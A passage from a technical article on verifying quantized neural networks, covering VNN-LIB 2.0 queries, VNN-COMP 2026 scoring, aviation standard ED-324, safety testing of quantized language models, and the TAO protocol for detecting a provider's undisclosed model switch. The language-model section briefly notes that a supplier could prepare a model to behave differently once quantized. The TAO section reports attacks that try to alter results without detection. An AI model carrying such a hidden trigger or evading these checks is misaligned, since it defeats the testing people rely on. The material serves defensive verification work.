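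In version 2.0, each query declares a type for every input and output, such as float32 or int16, and a counterexample must consist of values of the declared types. With 8-bit integer inputs, for example, the query covers only images that 8-bit pixels can represent. To use real arithmetic, a query must declare every type as "real". Roy and colleagues describe this as explicit permission for the solver to give an answer that may be unsound for the running network. They allowed such queries to avoid excluding the many existing solvers that reason over the real numbers.

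The new version can also describe several networks in one query. An author can declare two networks isomorphic, meaning they have the same graph but possibly different weights, so that the solver can reuse bounds from one when it analyses the other. Roy and colleagues mention checking equivalence after quantization as a use for this. The two networks may have different number types, but both sides of any comparison must have the same type. The quantized network would therefore have to convert its 8-bit integer scores back to floating point before a query could compare them with 32-bit floating-point scores.

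A "real" query can't contain any other type, so a developer can't use a single query to check how far an integer network deviates from the real-arithmetic network, although a transferred certificate depends on that deviation. The developer can instead compare the integer network with the 32-bit network, then account separately for the much smaller difference between 32-bit and real arithmetic.

VNN-LIB 2.0 doesn't define what the network computes, because ONNX has no formal semantics. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, the ONNX documentation describes the convolution operator in a single sentence without a mathematical definition. Roy and colleagues therefore define VNN-LIB relative to a "network theory", a precise description of the model format that someone has to supply for each version of ONNX. A working group has been developing such a description for a subset of ONNX since 2024 but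 had not announced a release date by 2026. Until a suitable description exists, a typed query specifies which numbers go into and come out of the network, but the rounding inside it still depends on the runtime.

### What a result in the verification competition means

Ladner and colleagues report that every benchmark in the main track of VNN-COMP 2026 came with both version 1.0 and version 2.0 specifications. The tools handled most of the new specifications and fell back to the old ones for unsupported constructs. The organizers want to use only version 2.0 next year.

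The competition specifies the arithmetic for counterexamples but not for proofs. When a tool reports a counterexample, the organizers run that input through ONNX Runtime 1.26.0 on a CPU and ignore the output the tool reported. In earlier years they allowed small violations of the specification, which could slightly enlarge the input region and make a robust sample attackable, so two tools could give opposite answers and both be right. Since 2026, the input has to lie exactly within the region, and only the output has a tolerance, which is 0.0001.

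A tool may claim that an input makes a competing class win or tie. The table shows how the organizers would treat that claim, depending on the difference between the two classes' scores in the reference run.

| Original class's score minus competing score | Classification | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| −0.00005 | Correct | Full points, and any tool that certified the sample loses 150 |
| 0.00005 | Correct with tolerance | Full points, but certificates from other tools stand |
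| 0.001 | Incorrect | The tool that reported it loses 150 points |

The competition's results are reproducible, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that they still depend on the implementation, so the same input could fall into another category on a different runtime. A certificate that survives the competition has not been contradicted in one particular floating-point CPU environment. The competition does not test it on an 8-bit version of the network.

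One benchmark does use low-bit networks, which recognize German traffic signs. Its three networks have between 0.9 and 1.8 million parameters each, and their weights are −1 or 1. The two more accurate ones classify 96.45% and 95.28% of the German test images correctly, but their batch normalization layers have 2,368 and 832 real-valued parameters, so they still need some real arithmetic. The third has only binary parameters and classifies 81.54% correctly. The benchmark's 45 instances cover three images per network, each at radii of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15.

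How much a result of "no counterexample exists" guarantees also depends on the tool. SobolBox, one of the 2026 entries, samples the network's inputs, optimizes the most promising ones and reports that the property holds if the outputs it found stay within the limits. Its developer calls these answers high-confidence but unsound. Another entry, NNV, includes a method that scales to larger networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees. A developer who cites a verification result should therefore name the method as well as the tool.

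Sound methods can have faulty implementations, and the competition includes two benchmarks that test for this. SAT ReLU turns 100 logical formulas into small networks, half of them built to have a counterexample. SoundnessBench hides counterexamples that ordinary gradient attacks are unlikely to find, so a tool that certifies one of these samples is known to be wrong.

### Aviation guidance for converted models

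Aviation regulators already require evidence that software on an aircraft does what its developers intended. The aviation standards organizations SAE International and EUROCAE have worked since 2019 on a joint standard for machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983, which is not yet in force. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft, reported about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and a target publication date of June 2026. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited further comments from August to mid-September 2025. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

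The first edition of the standard will cover only models that learn from labelled data and don't change after deployment. It will apply up to development assurance level C, the middle of five levels, which is for functions whose failure would have major but not catastrophic consequences. Developers won't be able to use it if a hazard assessment calls for a stricter level.

The presentation doesn't include a specific test for a model that a developer quantizes after training, but its central concept still applies to such a model. The standard treats the model, the data processing it needs to run, and the software or hardware that implements both as one "machine learning constituent". This covers more than the network in a typical robustness proof, because it includes the resizing and rescaling of inputs as well as the implementation. A certificate for the 32-bit network would describe an intermediate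 product of development, and a developer who relied on it would have to show why it applies to the implementation.

The draft also takes what the presentation calls a performance-based approach, in which safety means reaching set thresholds with an accepted level of error. A robustness certificate could be evidence that a model meets such a threshold, such as a minimum share of test images whose classification no small perturbation can change. But nothing in the presentation suggests that a developer would need a formal proof, and tests on the final implementation could probably provide this evidence too.

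### Large language models

Developers commonly release language models in 4- and 8-bit versions. Many of these versions round only the weights and keep activations in 16-bit floating point, so a proof would have to account for the order of additions as well as the rounded weights.

The networks in VNN-COMP 2026 show how far complete verification is from that scale. The largest one whose size Ladner and colleagues list is an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, appear in several benchmarks. The networks in one image-generation benchmark, which include vision transformers, have up to 68 million parameters but take only five numbers as input. The benchmark devoted to vision transformers uses whole images as input, but its two networks have only two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. Their designers kept them this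 small because vision transformers are difficult to verify. A language model with 8 billion parameters is about 100,000 times as large as either.

Text also makes it harder to define a small change. A change to an image can be limited to a few grey levels, but replacing one letter in a sentence can change several of the tokens that the model receives. The competition's safeNLP benchmark deals with this by verifying a small filter instead of a language model. It has two such networks, one for questions about whether the user is talking to a robot and one for medical requests. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The filter sorts this list into one of two classes, using a single hidden layer of 128 neurons and about 4,200 parameters.

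To define the region to verify, the benchmark's designers vary a sentence by changing characters, words or the whole phrasing, and compute the 30 numbers for each variation. They draw the smallest box that contains the results, and the verifier checks that the filter gives the same answer for every point in the box. Such a proof covers the generated variations and all the points between them, but not a paraphrase whose numbers lie outside the box.

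If the developer later quantizes the language model that produces the 30 numbers, every sentence moves to a slightly different point, and some variations may land outside the box even if the filter itself is unchanged. For example, if quantization moved one coordinate from 0.40 to 0.43 and the old box ended at 0.41, the old certificate would no longer cover that sentence. Recomputing the boxes with the quantized model solves this for the generated variations.

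A filter of this kind can support a precise claim about which requests reach the language model, but not about how the model answers them. Developers test the answers by measuring, for example, the share of harmful requests the model refuses or the share of factual questions it answers correctly. Test results for the original model don't transfer to the quantized version, for the same reason that a certificate doesn't. A supplier could also prepare a model to behave differently once it is quantized, so the tests have to use the exact file that will run.

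Comparing averages can miss changes in how a model handles individual requests. Suppose a full-precision model refuses 470 out of 500 harmful requests and its 4-bit version refuses 465. The 4-bit version might answer five more requests and otherwise behave identically, or it might answer 25 requests that the original refused and refuse 20 that the original answered. Telling these cases apart requires comparing the two models request by request. Net figures also hid changes in both directions in the MNIST experiment of Giacobbe and colleagues.

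The number of requests limits what a test can establish. If the quantized model gives no harmful answers to 300 randomly chosen requests, its true failure rate on requests of that kind could be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. If it gives none to 3,000, the limit falls to about 0.1%. These limits don't apply when an attacker searches for wording that gets a harmful answer.

### Checking which model a provider runs

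Many people use language models through a provider's servers and can't inspect the model file. The provider can switch to a lower-precision version to save money without telling them, which would make any earlier test or certificate irrelevant. *TAO* (Yao, Su et al., 2026) describes a protocol that lets others detect such a switch.

The model's owner publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights and the network's graph. For each request, the provider commits to the input and output and records the device type, the versions of its routines and the number formats. Anyone with comparable hardware can repeat the calculation within a set period. If the results differ by more than an agreed tolerance, the two sides narrow the dispute to a single operation, which is then checked with a formula or by a small committee.

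A tolerance is necessary because the same 32-bit network gives slightly different results on different GPUs. Yao and colleagues measured the usual differences for each operation and found them 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the worst-case rounding bounds for transformers. They then tried to alter the results without being detected. Up to 2.4% of these attacks on Qwen3-8B, a language model, succeeded against the worst-case bounds alone, and none succeeded against the measured tolerances. The protocol slowed the model's responses by 0.3%. These tests do not prove that no attack can succeed against the measured tolerances.

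The protocol establishes which network ran, but not whether it is robust. It complements a certificate by linking the proof to the computation. The experiments covered networks in 32-bit floating point. The check would be simpler for a network that uses only integers. Two devices with the same rounding rule and enough bits for their sums should give identical results, so any difference would show that something had changed.

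### Claims from weakest to strongest

The table lists the claims a developer could make about a quantized network, with the check that each one needs.

| Claim | Evidence | Necessary check |
|---|---|---|
| The original network is certified | A proof in real arithmetic | None that would extend it to the quantized network |
| Accuracy has barely changed | Test set | Run the test on the device, with its own input processing |
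| The attacks we tried failed | Attacks on the quantized network | Include attacks without gradients, attacks with rescaled scores and transferred attacks |
| The prediction is stable with a stated probability | Randomized smoothing | Deploy the noise and the vote, not just the network |
| The original's certificate carries over | Margin larger than the proven deviation | Cover the whole ball, the rounding of activations and the runtime's rounding rule |
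| The integer network has no counterexample in the ball | Direct certification | Confirm that the device computes the same integers as the verified model |
| The device has no counterexample in the ball | Direct certification and a proof about the implementation | Check the proof with a separate program |

The certified accuracy of a full-precision network is neither a lower nor an upper limit on the robust accuracy of its quantized version, because rounding can create counterexamples or remove them. Ladner and colleagues include a network trained for certification whose certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 66.04% at a radius of 2 grey levels. α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 658 of the 10,000 images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, so the true robust accuracy could be as high as 72.62%. If a developer rounds this network to 8 bits, 66.04% remains correct for the original but may not hold for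 the 8-bit version.

A transferred certificate gives the same guarantee as a direct one for a given device, but it can cover several runtimes if the deviation bound accounts for each runtime's rounding rules. In both cases, the claim should include the sample or test set, the radius, the distance measure and the details in the table at the start of this section.

A few test images are not enough to confirm that a device computes the verified function. The developer can compare every layer's integers with those of the verifier's model on many inputs, including inputs at the edge of the certified ball. The developer can also check the scaling step on every possible sum, as described above, and rule out overflow with a simple calculation from the size of the weights. These two checks come close to proving each layer correct, and the main remaining risk is an error in the routines that multiply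 and add.

The strongest claim also requires trust in the verifier. Some verifiers can produce a proof that a much simpler program checks. Marabou, a verifier for real-arithmetic networks, does this, but its built-in checker uses floating-point numbers and could make rounding errors. Another checker for Marabou's proofs, written in Imandra, a language designed for formal reasoning, computes exactly but runs more slowly. A checker for a quantized network would also have to account for integer rounding, and none of the quantized-network tools compared by Cordeiro and colleagues produces proofs that can be checked this way.
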